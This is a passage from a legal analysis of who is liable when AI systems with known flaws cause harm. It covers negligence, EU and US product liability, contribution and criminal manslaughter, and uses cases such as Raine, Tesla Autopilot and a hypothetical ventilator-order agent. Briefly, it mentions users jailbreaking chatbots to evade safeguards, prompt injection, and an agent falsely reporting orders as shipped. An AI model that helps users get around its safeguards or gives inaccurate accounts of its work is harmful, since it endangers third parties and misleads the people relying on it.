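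The psychotherapist example comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. OpenAI can argue that it was not treating anyone. It also says that it could not have identified whom to protect, because more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or to any claimant. *Dorset Yacht* gives that second argument some support, because Lord Diplock would have limited the officers' duty to people whose property was near the island and likely to be taken or damaged by the boys as they escaped.

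The families have a reply to each argument. They can say that OpenAI didn't need a list of victims, because it had the user's account details and could have called the police, who could have found out whom she meant to hurt. They can also say that OpenAI did more than fail to stop her if ChatGPT helped her plan the attack and showed her how to avoid its safeguards. A company normally has a duty to protect strangers from somebody else's violence only if there is a special relationship, but it must take care in its own conduct even without one.

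Causation will be difficult to prove. The families would have to show either that a call to the police in June 2025 would probably have prevented an attack the following February, or that ChatGPT's answers made a difference to someone who, according to OpenAI, cut her use of it by more than 90 per cent after updates she disliked. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police about the account, but that is not an admission that the law required OpenAI to do so. According to EconoTimes, the court has not ruled on OpenAI's liability, and a hearing on the motion to dismiss is due on 11 February 2027.

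### The driver who dropped his phone

An American jury has divided the blame for a fatal crash between Tesla and a driver who misused Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

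Tesla argued that McGee was solely responsible because he had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and because Tesla had told drivers to pay attention. The claimants answered that Tesla knew drivers trusted Autopilot too much and still let them use it on roads it was not designed for. They had good support in a 2017 document from the National Transportation Safety Board, which recommended after an earlier fatal crash that manufacturers confine such systems to suitable roads and monitor drivers' attention better.

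In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It put the claimants' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

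The case is a close parallel to those involving AI agents in that distracted drivers are a known failure of driver assistance, as jailbreaks are of chatbots. The jury did not accept that the driver's obvious carelessness excused a company that had been told to expect it. A jury verdict is not a precedent, though. The driver, McGee, also never meant to hurt anyone, and jurors may be less willing to blame a company when the other wrongdoer is a murderer.

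### Knife makers and sources of danger

English law is more reluctant to make one person pay for another's deliberate wrong. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals started a fire in an empty cinema, and it spread to the buildings next door. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owners were not liable, because they did not know that youths had been breaking in and lighting fires. Lord Goff said there was generally no duty to stop others from deliberately causing harm, but he allowed exceptions, including one for a defendant who creates a source of danger that others can foreseeably set off. His example was a villager who keeps fireworks in an unlocked shed, where mischievous boys are likely to find them.

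The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks the supplier of an AI system could be liable on this basis, but only rarely. It again compares the supplier to a knife maker, who is not liable even though some stabbings are foreseeable.

*Begum v Maran* (2021) is the modern case that comes closest to such liability. Hamida Begum's husband fell to his death while breaking up an oil tanker on a beach in Bangladesh. She sued a British company involved in the tanker's sale, alleging that it knew the ship would go to a yard where workers regularly died. The Court of Appeal did not decide whether the company was liable, but it refused to dismiss the claim before trial. It thought the argument about creating a danger was unusual and might fail, but was not hopeless.

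A company that runs a chatbot often has some idea of what a particular user will do, because it receives every request, and it can refuse the request or close the account. A knife maker loses control of the knife when it sells it and never finds out what the buyer wants it for. A deployer could compare itself to the knife maker and say that Begum's case was exceptional because the company there allegedly knew where the ship was going, but that comparison is often inaccurate. A deployer might be better compared to a shop assistant who sells a knife to a customer after hearing him say whom he means to stab.

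The Taskforce's comparison suits some suppliers better than others. A developer that releases an open-weight model sees as little of its users as a knife maker does, and it cannot recall the model once people have copied it. Whether it was careless to release the model is a separate question, and knowing how easily testers could remove the safeguards would help answer it. A chatbot company is also closer to the knife maker when a user asks an ordinary question for a secret purpose, as the Florida gunman may have done.

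### Sharing the blame

Even if misuse does not excuse a deployer, it may reduce what the deployer has to pay. English courts reduce an injured person's damages by a fair amount, given that person's share of responsibility. Most American states do much the same under comparative fault, which California also applies in product liability cases. In a few states, including Maryland and Virginia, a claimant who was at all careless still recovers nothing for negligence.

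*Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999) is the English case most like *Raine*. Martin Lynch hanged himself in a London police cell after a doctor had advised officers to watch him. The police admitted they had been careless but argued that Lynch, who was of sound mind, had broken the chain of causation by his own deliberate act. The House of Lords thought it would make no sense to impose a duty to prevent a suicide and then excuse the police because the suicide happened, but it halved the damages.

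Some American courts would not make that reduction. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a hospital could not blame a suicidal patient for the self-harm it was supposed to prevent. Adam Raine was not in anyone's custody, so a California court might not go that far. But jurors judge a child by the care expected of a child of the same age and experience, so they might well give a distressed 16-year-old only a small share of the blame.

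The rules differ much more when the other wrongdoer is a third person. Suppose the ventilator patient's losses are $1 million, half for medical bills and lost earnings and half for pain and suffering. The jury finds the shop 40 per cent responsible and someone else 60 per cent. The table shows what the patient could recover from the shop, with the English figures converted to dollars for comparison.

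| Who bears the other 60 per cent | California | Florida | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient, for tricking the chatbot | $400,000 | Nothing | $400,000 |
| A careless courier | $700,000 | $400,000 | $1 million |
| A criminal who hijacked the agent | $700,000 | Probably $1 million | $1 million |

For the situation in the top row, a claimant who was more than half to blame recovers nothing in most Florida negligence cases. In California, a careless defendant owes the full medical bills and lost earnings even if others share the blame, but only its own percentage of the damages for pain. A California court applied that rule in *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), in which a gunman shot a man outside a bar and the jury found the gunman 75 per cent responsible and the bar 20 per cent. In England, each wrongdoer owes the whole sum and can then claim a contribution from the others.

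Florida's last figure comes from *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), in which a man was shot in a shop's car park. The state's Supreme Court held that a careless business cannot reduce its share by blaming the deliberate criminal it should have guarded against. The legislature changed this rule for property owners in 2023, but the change does not mention software. A deployer sued in Florida could therefore pay less if a third party was careless, as McGee was, than if the third party meant harm. The English rule can cost a deployer just as much, because a right to contribution is worth nothing against a hacker nobody can find.

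## How does product liability treat a known flaw that cannot be removed?

In a negligence case, the shop can defend itself by showing that it ran a sensible daily check and that the false entry got through anyway. The maker of a defective product usually cannot use this defence, because under strict liability the patient only has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

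Product liability would help the ventilator patient most when a known failure persists despite every reasonable precaution, which is also when negligence law helps least. But the patient would have to find a defendant who counts as the product's manufacturer, and the shop usually doesn't. The patient would also have to persuade a court that a system with a published failure rate is defective and not merely imperfect.

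### When a deployer counts as a manufacturer

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive for products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The date was 9 December until the EU corrected it in May.) Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, even if they injure somebody in 2028.

The new directive counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The same recital covers software that customers use over the internet, so the developer could not avoid liability by running the agent on its own servers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

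A deployer's position depends on what it did with the system:

| What the shop does | Its position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Uses another company's agent to process its own orders | Probably neither manufacturer nor importer |
| Builds an agent for its own use | Manufacturer |
| Supplies another company's agent to clinics under the shop's own name | Manufacturer |
| Brings an American agent onto the EU market by selling it to clinics | Importer, liable as well as the developer |
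| Resells an agent already on the EU market | Liable only if no responsible EU company can be identified and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request |
| Substantially modifies an agent outside the developer's control and puts it into service | Treated as the manufacturer |

Where product safety rules don't define a substantial modification, a change counts as one only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk or changes the hazard. Retraining an agent built for stationery orders to decide which ventilator orders to send first would probably qualify, but telling it to write politer emails would not. But the law treats a manufacturer as controlling any modification it authorises or consents to, so a developer that sells a retraining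 service may remain responsible for the result.

The shop in the original example only uses the agent, so the patient probably cannot sue it under the directive. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue deployers, but the European Commission has withdrawn it, as SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* notes. The patient can still sue the shop under national negligence law, but without the new directive's help with proof. A patient who could sue either company would probably choose the developer.

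### What makes an AI system defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in Article 7 apply to documented failures of AI systems. Jailbreaking a chatbot may be a reasonably foreseeable use of it. A successful prompt injection may be evidence that the developer did not meet safety-related cybersecurity requirements. Courts also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release and how other products are likely to affect it. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

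Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used solely for professional purposes, and loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. The patient can therefore claim for the injury, but the clinic cannot claim for its lost income.

Fabricated facts may fall outside the directive. In *VI v Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader who did so had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. Recital 13 of the new directive also excludes information from the definition of a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's false medical advice is information too, while the injured user could reply that the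 software malfunctioned by producing it. A false "shipped" entry is easier to classify as a malfunction, because the agent made it while carrying out a task rather than giving advice.

The patient will rarely have the developer's test results, so the directive makes it easier to get evidence. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose what it has. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

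- the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

The court also presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only needs to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

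The rule on obvious malfunctions resembles Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction doctrine, but under the rule the court presumes a defect rather than carelessness. A developer therefore cannot rebut the presumption merely by proving that it was careful.

Article 13 also settles much of the argument about intervening acts, because the developer still owes the injured person full compensation when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The directive's recitals give the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity weakness, which would include many prompt injections. The injured person's own fault can still reduce the compensation, even to nothing, so a user who jailbreaks a chatbot and gets hurt may recover little.

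### The defence that nobody could have found the defect

To use the development-risk defence in Article 11, the manufacturer has to prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

The 1985 directive contained a similar defence, which the Court of Justice interpreted in *Commission v United Kingdom* (Case C-300/95, 1997). Under the British statute, a court asks whether a producer of similar products might have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission objected that this was too generous to producers. The Court dismissed the case because nothing showed that British judges would apply the statute wrongly. But it held that the test depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what was usual in the industry. As an example of inaccessible knowledge, the Court's Advocate General had described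 research published only in Chinese in Manchuria, which a European producer might fairly have missed.

An academic paper on prompt injection would therefore defeat the defence even if the manufacturer had never read it. The same applies to a small deployer that counts as a manufacturer, although in a negligence claim a court would not expect an ordinary shop to read such papers.

The new directive also extends the period during which new knowledge can defeat the defence. Under the 1985 directive, that period ended when the producer put the product into circulation. It now continues while the product is within the manufacturer's control, which includes any time when the manufacturer can supply updates. If a developer releases an agent in March, a researcher publishes an account of the agent's false reports in April and a patient suffers an injury in June, the developer probably cannot use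 the defence.

Article 11 joins the two dates with "or", so a developer might argue that it only has to prove the defect was undiscoverable at release. That reading would make the second date pointless, because a defect that was still undiscoverable at the later date would also have been undiscoverable at release.

### Differences between countries

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In September, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and 12 other countries had draft laws (Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe, 2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

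If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The patient has to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

Under Article 18, countries may also keep existing laws that exclude the development-risk defence, or introduce exclusions for particular categories of product if these are proportionate and in the public interest. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, Hungary will limit it for medicines, and Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. Luxembourg excluded it under the 1985 directive but had announced nothing about the new one. None of these exceptions is specific to AI.

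Finland and Sweden have also dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts of the rule on excessive difficulty of proof, which could help claimants. The directive may not allow this. Lanphear and colleagues expect claimants to choose the countries with the most favourable rules.

### Infected blood and a bursting bottle

The most important ruling on known failures is the Queen's Bench Division's *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001). The 114 claimants had contracted hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products. *Comparison of Civil Liability for Defective Products* explains that specialists had known about the risk of hepatitis from transfusions since at least the 1970s, but scientists did not identify the hepatitis C virus until 1988. The UK began routine screening in September 1991.

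The blood authority argued that it could use the development-risk defence if it had no way to discover the infection in a particular bag, and pointed out that it had to supply hospitals with blood. Mr Justice Burton rejected the defence. He held that once accessible information has revealed a risk, "the producer continues to produce and supply at his own risk", even if the producer cannot identify the dangerous item.

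Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 1995, after a reusable mineral-water bottle burst and injured a child. The company's inspections may have been unable to detect the bottle's hairline crack, but people in the trade already knew that such bottles could burst. Some lawyers read the ruling to mean that the defence never covers an individual faulty item. Burton thought it could cover one, but only until that kind of fault became known.

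A developer that publishes a rate of one false report in 2,000 orders is in much the same position as the blood authority. It knows that false reports happen but cannot tell which order will produce one. On Burton's reasoning, the defence fails. It would also fail at a rate of one in 50,000, because it depends on whether anyone could have discovered the flaw, not on how often the flaw causes harm. A developer that never measured the rate would also lose the defence if researchers had already reported the problem.

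### Is an imperfect system defective?

The developer's better argument is that an imperfect agent is not defective in the first place. Burton accepted that a product may not be defective if the public fully understands and accepts its risk. The legal publisher i-law gives knives, alcohol and tobacco as examples. A developer could argue that everyone knows AI systems make mistakes.

That may be true of chatbot users, who have usually seen a notice to check the answers, but it is less convincing for the ventilator patient. In the blood case, doctors knew about the risk but rarely told their patients, and Burton held that the doctors' knowledge was irrelevant to what the public could expect. A system card is read mainly by engineers, so a ventilator patient would not learn from it that software might lose an order.

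Burton also distinguished standard products, which are as the producer intended, from non-standard ones. An infected bag was non-standard because it differed from the clean bags. The authority replied that all the bags were equally defective because all carried the risk, which Burton called "a very philosophical approach". The authority's argument fits software better, because every copy of the agent is the same and occasionally misreports an order. A court would therefore probably treat the agent as a standard product, like a drug with a known side effect, and compare it with similar products on the market. Burton acknowledged that such cases would be harder to decide.

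Later English judges have disagreed with Burton's refusal to consider the cost and difficulty of avoiding a risk. He thought that considering them would bring negligence back into the law, but in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), both about artificial hips, High Court judges held that they could be relevant, and the claimants lost. On that approach, a developer could argue that the agent's benefits justify a small number of false reports.

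The Court of Justice has been stricter about medical devices. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a manufacturer had found that a component in some of its pacemakers might fail early. The Court held that every pacemaker in the group could count as defective, without proof that its own component had failed, because patients depend on the devices and the risk was abnormal. The ventilator patient could use this ruling against an agent that misreports orders far more often than its competitors. The ruling would be less useful against an agent that is as reliable as any available, and the law on unremovable flaws is most uncertain in that case.

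### American design and warning claims

In the United States, courts usually consider foreseeability when deciding whether a product is defective at all. The products volume of the Third Restatement of Torts (1998) recognises three kinds of defect:

- Manufacturing defect: the product departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was.
- Design defect: a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and the product is not reasonably safe without it.
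- Inadequate warning: reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

A false report does not look like a manufacturing defect if every copy of the agent has the same tendency to make them. Under the design test, the patient has to identify a safer design, which helps the developer if nobody knows how to stop the model from making false reports. But the safer design can change another part of the agent instead of the model. If the developer could cheaply have built the agent so that only a courier's scan changed an order to "shipped", that would be a reasonable alternative design, even though the model would be no more truthful.

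Some states are more favourable to claimants. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can win by proving that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The claimant can instead prove that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. American courts are still working out when software is a product, although the judge in *Garcia* allowed product claims about the design of an app.

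The system card would help the developer against a claim that it failed to warn the shop. It would help less against a claim that the design was defective, because a warning does not excuse a maker that could reasonably have made the product safer.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that asbestos companies could be liable for failing to warn of dangers even if nobody could have known about them at the time. The court thought the companies could spread the cost of the injuries, and that liability would give them more reason to invest in safety research. Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, it confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. The California Supreme Court also rejected liability for unknowable risks in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), and most American courts take the same view. That rule protects a developer from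 a warning claim about a failure that nobody could have discovered, but not about one it described in its own system card.

American law also treats infected blood differently. In *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970), the Illinois Supreme Court held a hospital strictly liable for blood infected with hepatitis, even though the hospital had no way to detect it. The legislature soon reversed that result, and nearly every state now protects blood suppliers from strict liability by statute. If a false report gets past the best available design, the patient would probably lose a design claim under the Restatement test, but would win under Burton's approach if the public was entitled to expect a safer product.

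### England's gap for software

Burton's ruling is English, but a patient in England probably could not use it against the developer of an online agent, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover pure software. Mills & Reeve reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks the Act is unlikely to apply to most professional AI tools. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law*, which discusses the Taskforce's earlier draft, notes that the Act does apply to AI in a tangible product such as a CD-ROM. A patient's rights could therefore depend on whether the shop received its software on a disc or downloaded it.

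Northern Ireland also has to implement the new EU directive by 9 December, as CMS's *Transposition Time* explains. A patient in Belfast may then have a claim that a patient in Liverpool does not have.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, wants to close this gap. Its consultation paper *Product liability*, published on 8 October 2026, provisionally proposes that the product liability regime cover software and AI systems however the supplier delivers them. Courts could presume a defect in cases where evidence is exceptionally difficult, and the existing defences would stay but be updated for digital products. Freshfields reports that the review would consider whether the development-risk defence should change because suppliers can update software. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year,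 so any new law is unlikely before 2028.

According to *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026), the UK government plans a separate consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for such breaches. The consultation could affect claims about prompt injection.

### Recovering the money from the developer

A deployer that has paid the patient will want the developer to reimburse it. If both are liable under the EU directive, the patient can claim the whole sum from either, and the one that pays can seek reimbursement from the other under national law. That right would help an importer, though the importer might have to sue a developer on another continent.

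In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 allows the shop to claim a contribution only from someone who is also liable to the patient for the same damage. That may rule out the maker of a general-purpose model. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce doubts the maker would owe a duty of care over unforeseeable uses. The shop would then have to rely on its contract.

Contracts between AI providers and their customers often allocate the risk, as Slaughter and May point out, but a small customer may have little chance to negotiate. Suppose the shop pays $6,000 a year for the agent and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If the shop has to pay a patient $400,000, it can recover at most $6,000 from the developer. The EU directive prevents a company from using such a limit against the injured person, but does not generally prohibit it between businesses.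 English courts can strike down unreasonable limits in a supplier's standard terms, though that protection may not cover a contract with an American developer.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify the risks. The EU directive covers the opposite situation, in which the software maker is the smaller company. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product can make a binding agreement to give up its right to recover from that company.

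If the shop knew about the flaw, it will find it even harder to recover its money. If the system card disclosed the false reports, the developer can argue it supplied the product it had described. *Lambert v Lewis* (1982) also counts against the shop. A farmer kept using a towing hitch after he should have realised it was broken, and his trailer came loose and hit a car, killing two people. The trial judge held the hitch's manufacturer 75 per cent responsible and the farmer 25 per cent. The farmer tried to recover his share from the dealer who had sold him the hitch, but the House of Lords rejected the claim because his loss resulted from his own decision to keep using it. A shop that leaves its agent running after a clinic reports a missing order would face the same argument.

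## When does deploying a system with a known flaw become a crime?

Suppose the ventilator patient dies, and the police investigate the manager who bought the ordering agent and decided how the shop would use it. In a negligence claim, the shop would probably have constructive knowledge of the warning in the agent's system card. A criminal court usually cannot treat the manager as knowing about a warning they never learned of, because for most serious crimes the prosecution has to prove what the accused actually knew or suspected.

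The difference comes from what each court does with its finding. A civil court has to leave a loss with somebody, and it seems fair to choose the careless party over the injured one, even if the carelessness was only a failure to think. A criminal court can send someone to prison, and many lawyers doubt that a person who honestly saw no danger deserves that. (Whether the shop itself committed a crime depends on separate rules about whose fault counts as a company's.)

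### Recklessness

American lawyers usually start from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have partly copied. Section 2.02, reproduced in UMKC's *Model Penal Code*, defines a reckless person as one who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A criminally negligent person "should be aware" of such a risk but is not, and that failure must be a gross deviation from reasonable care. If a statute does not say what state of mind an offence requires, the Code requires at least recklessness. The Code treats recklessly causing a death as manslaughter and negligently causing one as negligent homicide, a lesser crime.

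The leading English case on recklessness is *R v G* (2003). Two boys, aged 11 and 12, lit newspapers outside a Co-op shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming the fire would go out. e-lawresources' *R v G & R [2003] 3 WLR House of Lords* reports that the fire spread to the shop and caused over £1 million of damage. The jury convicted them under an older rule, from *Caldwell*, that a person could be reckless by missing a risk that would have been obvious to a reasonable adult. The House of Lords quashed the convictions and overruled *Caldwell*. Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution* reports that the Lords thought it "neither moral nor just" to convict people, least of all children, because of what somebody else would have realised. In England a person is now reckless about a result if they are aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the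 circumstances known to them, to take that risk.

The English test does not require the risk to be substantial. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness*, an Australian report that compares the two systems, describes the English threshold as being aware of a risk and going ahead anyway. It adds that for many offences, going ahead must also have been unreasonable. An English manager could therefore be reckless for running quite a small risk without good reason. American lawyers disagree about whether a small but pointless risk can count as "substantial".

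The prosecution must prove that the accused was aware of the risk, and can do so by showing that they had read about a documented failure. But awareness is not enough by itself. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's drafters, who said that taking even a substantial risk need not be reckless if the person has a proper purpose, and gave the example of a surgeon. This matters most to a developer's staff, because those who wrote the system card can hardly deny knowing what it says and would have to argue that the risk was worth taking.

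Many managers know something vaguer than what the card says. They have seen a notice that AI can make mistakes, but have never thought about what a mistake could do to a patient. Ferzan (2001), in *Opaque Recklessness*, examines people who know that their conduct is risky but do not think through the particular harm. Ferzan argues that the Code's definition of recklessness does not cover them, so if they deserve punishment, legislators would have to widen that definition or create a new state of mind. The level-of-generality problem arises here too, but the description that counts is how the manager understood the risk.

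### Gross negligence and the unexamined eyes

England has no general crime of carelessly injuring someone, although there are special offences for driving and workplace safety. If the victim dies, prosecutors can charge gross negligence manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The defendant need not have been aware of the risk. According to *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for its lawyers, the jury considers whether a sensible person doing the same job would have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death. The conduct must also be "truly, exceptionally bad", and even very serious mistakes are nowhere near enough.

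The Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Rose* (2017) makes it very difficult to argue that an unread system card could satisfy this test on the grounds that a prudent manager would have read it. In February 2012, seven-year-old Vincent Barker went to a Boots optician in Ipswich for a routine eye test. Photographs taken before the test showed swelling of the optic nerve, which any competent optometrist would have referred urgently to a hospital. Honey Rose, the optometrist, recorded no concerns. Vincent died five months later from a build-up of fluid in the brain that surgeons could have treated. A jury convicted Rose because she had failed in her legal duty to examine the back of his eyes properly.

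The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that a jury may not consider what the defendant, Rose, would have known if she had done her duty. The boy she saw had come for a routine check and had no significant symptoms. A proper examination might always reveal something fatal, but a risk is obvious only if it is "clear and unambiguous" at the time, without further investigation. The court still called her conduct a serious breach of duty and left it to her regulator, as the Law Gazette reports.

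The system card is much like the photographs. It already existed, it showed the danger, and the manager's carelessness was in not looking at it. The prosecution could not use its contents to show that the risk was obvious. *Rose* is a medical case, but 2 Hare Court (2017), a set of barristers' chambers, sees no legal distinction between medical cases and health and safety cases.

Mullock (2018), in *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*, thinks *Rose* subtly changed the older test, so that the risk must actually have been obvious to the defendant. The result is odd, because an optometrist who glanced at the photographs and ignored them could be guilty of manslaughter, while one who never opened the file could not. The court left some room for prosecutions, saying the case might have been different if the boy had arrived with symptoms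 that pointed to the danger. A manager who has not read the card but has heard from several clinics about missing parcels has had a similar warning.

### Two restaurant owners

Later cases about food allergies are more like the shop's, because the defendants ran businesses and did not personally serve the victims. In December 2016 Megan Lee, aged 15, ordered a takeaway online, and her friend typed "Nuts, prawns" in the comments box. The food contained peanut protein, and Megan died. According to Crimeline's *Mohammed Kuddas [2019] EWCA Crim 837; [2019] 2 Cr App R 16*, the restaurant had no proper system for controlling allergens. Harun Rashid, who worked there, saw the comment and told nobody. The owner, Mohammed Kuddus, was cooking in the kitchen, and there was no evidence that he saw the comment.

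The jury convicted both men of manslaughter, but the Court of Appeal quashed Kuddus's conviction in 2019. He had a duty to set up a safe system, but the judge had wrongly let the jury treat him as knowing what the business knew. The court warned restaurant owners that they could not avoid their responsibilities by remaining "unsighted" on customers' orders, and said that failing to set up a safe system could still lead to a conviction in an appropriate case.

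An AI agent makes it much easier for a manager to be in Kuddus's position. If software processes every order, the manager may honestly never learn that a particular patient is waiting for a particular part. There may also be no one in Rashid's position, because only the agent processed the order.

But in 2017 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of Mohammed Zaman, the owner in a similar case, who had been sentenced to six years in prison. According to Gough Square Chambers, his restaurant served a curry containing peanuts to a customer who had asked about them and later died. Zaman had switched to peanut-based ingredients to save money, and for months he had no process to protect customers with allergies. Another customer had fallen ill at one of his restaurants about three weeks earlier. For the ventilator shop, a clinic's call about a missing part would be the equivalent of that earlier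 illness.

### Wilful blindness

Someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact can count as knowing it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It then hired an American lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying, and later said it had not known about SEB's patent. This was a civil case, but the US Supreme Court applied the criminal doctrine of wilful blindness, which it said requires a defendant both to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

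The Model Penal Code has a slightly different rule. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, even if they took no deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, unless they actually believe it does not exist.

A manager who tells the IT department, "Don't send me the system card, I don't want to know what's in it", is probably wilfully blind under either rule. A manager who means to read a very long system card but never gets round to it is not. The doctrine treats a strong suspicion as knowledge, so it does not apply to managers who suspect nothing, and most managers who have not read a system card are probably just busy. Prosecutors need the doctrine mainly for crimes that require knowledge. It adds less to a charge of recklessness, because a person who strongly suspects a danger is already aware of a risk.

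### The manager in three states of knowledge

The table assumes that the patient died because the agent falsely reported the part as shipped, that no clinic had complained before, and that the shop had no other check on life-critical orders.

| What the manager knew | Manslaughter under the Model Penal Code | Negligent homicide under the Code | Gross negligence manslaughter in England |
|---|---|---|---|
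| Had read the warning and realised a patient could die | Possible, if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable | Possible, and easier to prove | Possible, but the risk may be too small |
| Suspected the card contained something bad and avoided it | Possible, if the suspicion included a risk of death | Possible | Doubtful after *Rose*, though the warning in *Kuddus* helps the prosecution |
| Had never opened the card and suspected nothing | No | Possible, if missing the risk was a gross deviation | Very unlikely |

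American and English law differ most in the bottom row. Negligent homicide does not require awareness, so an American prosecutor could argue that anyone who lets new software fill orders for breathing equipment unchecked should see the danger without reading anything. But many jurors would probably consider this ordinary carelessness rather than a gross deviation.

A manager who knew everything could also escape liability because the risk of death was too small. Under *Broughton* (2020), a serious risk of death in English law must be much more than minimal or remote (Henderson Chambers, 2021). With the figures used earlier, the shop fills about 2,000 orders a year for breathing equipment, and its agent falsely reports about one of them as shipped. Those orders lead to 0.4 injuries a year. If one injury in ten is fatal, that is 0.04 deaths a year, or about one per 50,000 orders. A court might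 well call that risk remote. A prosecutor could answer that the chance of killing somebody in a given year is about 4 per cent. *Kuddus* gives this some support, because the test there concerns the risk to a class of people rather than to the particular victim.

These calculations matter much less once a clinic phones to say that a ventilator part has not arrived. On the same figures, the patient waiting for it has a one in 25 chance of dying. A manager who takes that call and does nothing runs a real risk of being convicted in either country, even if they never opened the system card.

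### Permitted risk

German criminal lawyers use the term permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*) for the idea that society tolerates some dangerous activities because they are useful. Under this idea, a person who takes the proper precautions does not commit a crime when the remaining danger causes harm. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) apply similar reasoning to machines that learn for themselves in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*

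Gless and colleagues reject the autonomy defence, because a zoo manager who releases a tiger cannot plead that tigers are uncontrollable. They also consider the opposite extreme, that the people behind a robot are responsible for everything it does because they can foresee that a self-learning machine might do almost anything. They fear that this rule would drive useful robots off the market, since even the greatest care could not protect anyone from prosecution. They point out that 3,377 people died on German roads in 2014, mostly through human error, and that self-driving cars might reduce the total.

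The article proposes limiting the duty of care as a compromise. Manufacturers and operators would have to use the best available knowledge and technology to build, test and monitor their machines. If they did, the law would attribute any remaining harm to society, which has agreed to accept it. The article argues for this approach over treating permitted risk as a justification, because it would be hard to tell a victim that the injury was justified.

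The protection would end if the company ignored reports of malfunctions or harm. If a self-driving car has isolated malfunctions that the producer cannot explain or fix by reprogramming, Gless and colleagues would require the producer to withdraw it. German courts have punished managers for ignoring such reports. In the *Lederspray* case (1990), customers had developed breathing problems after using a leather spray, and the company's directors decided not to recall it. The Federal Court of Justice largely upheld their convictions even though scientists had not identified the harmful ingredient. Such a court would probably not accept a manager's argument that nobody understands why the agent makes false reports.

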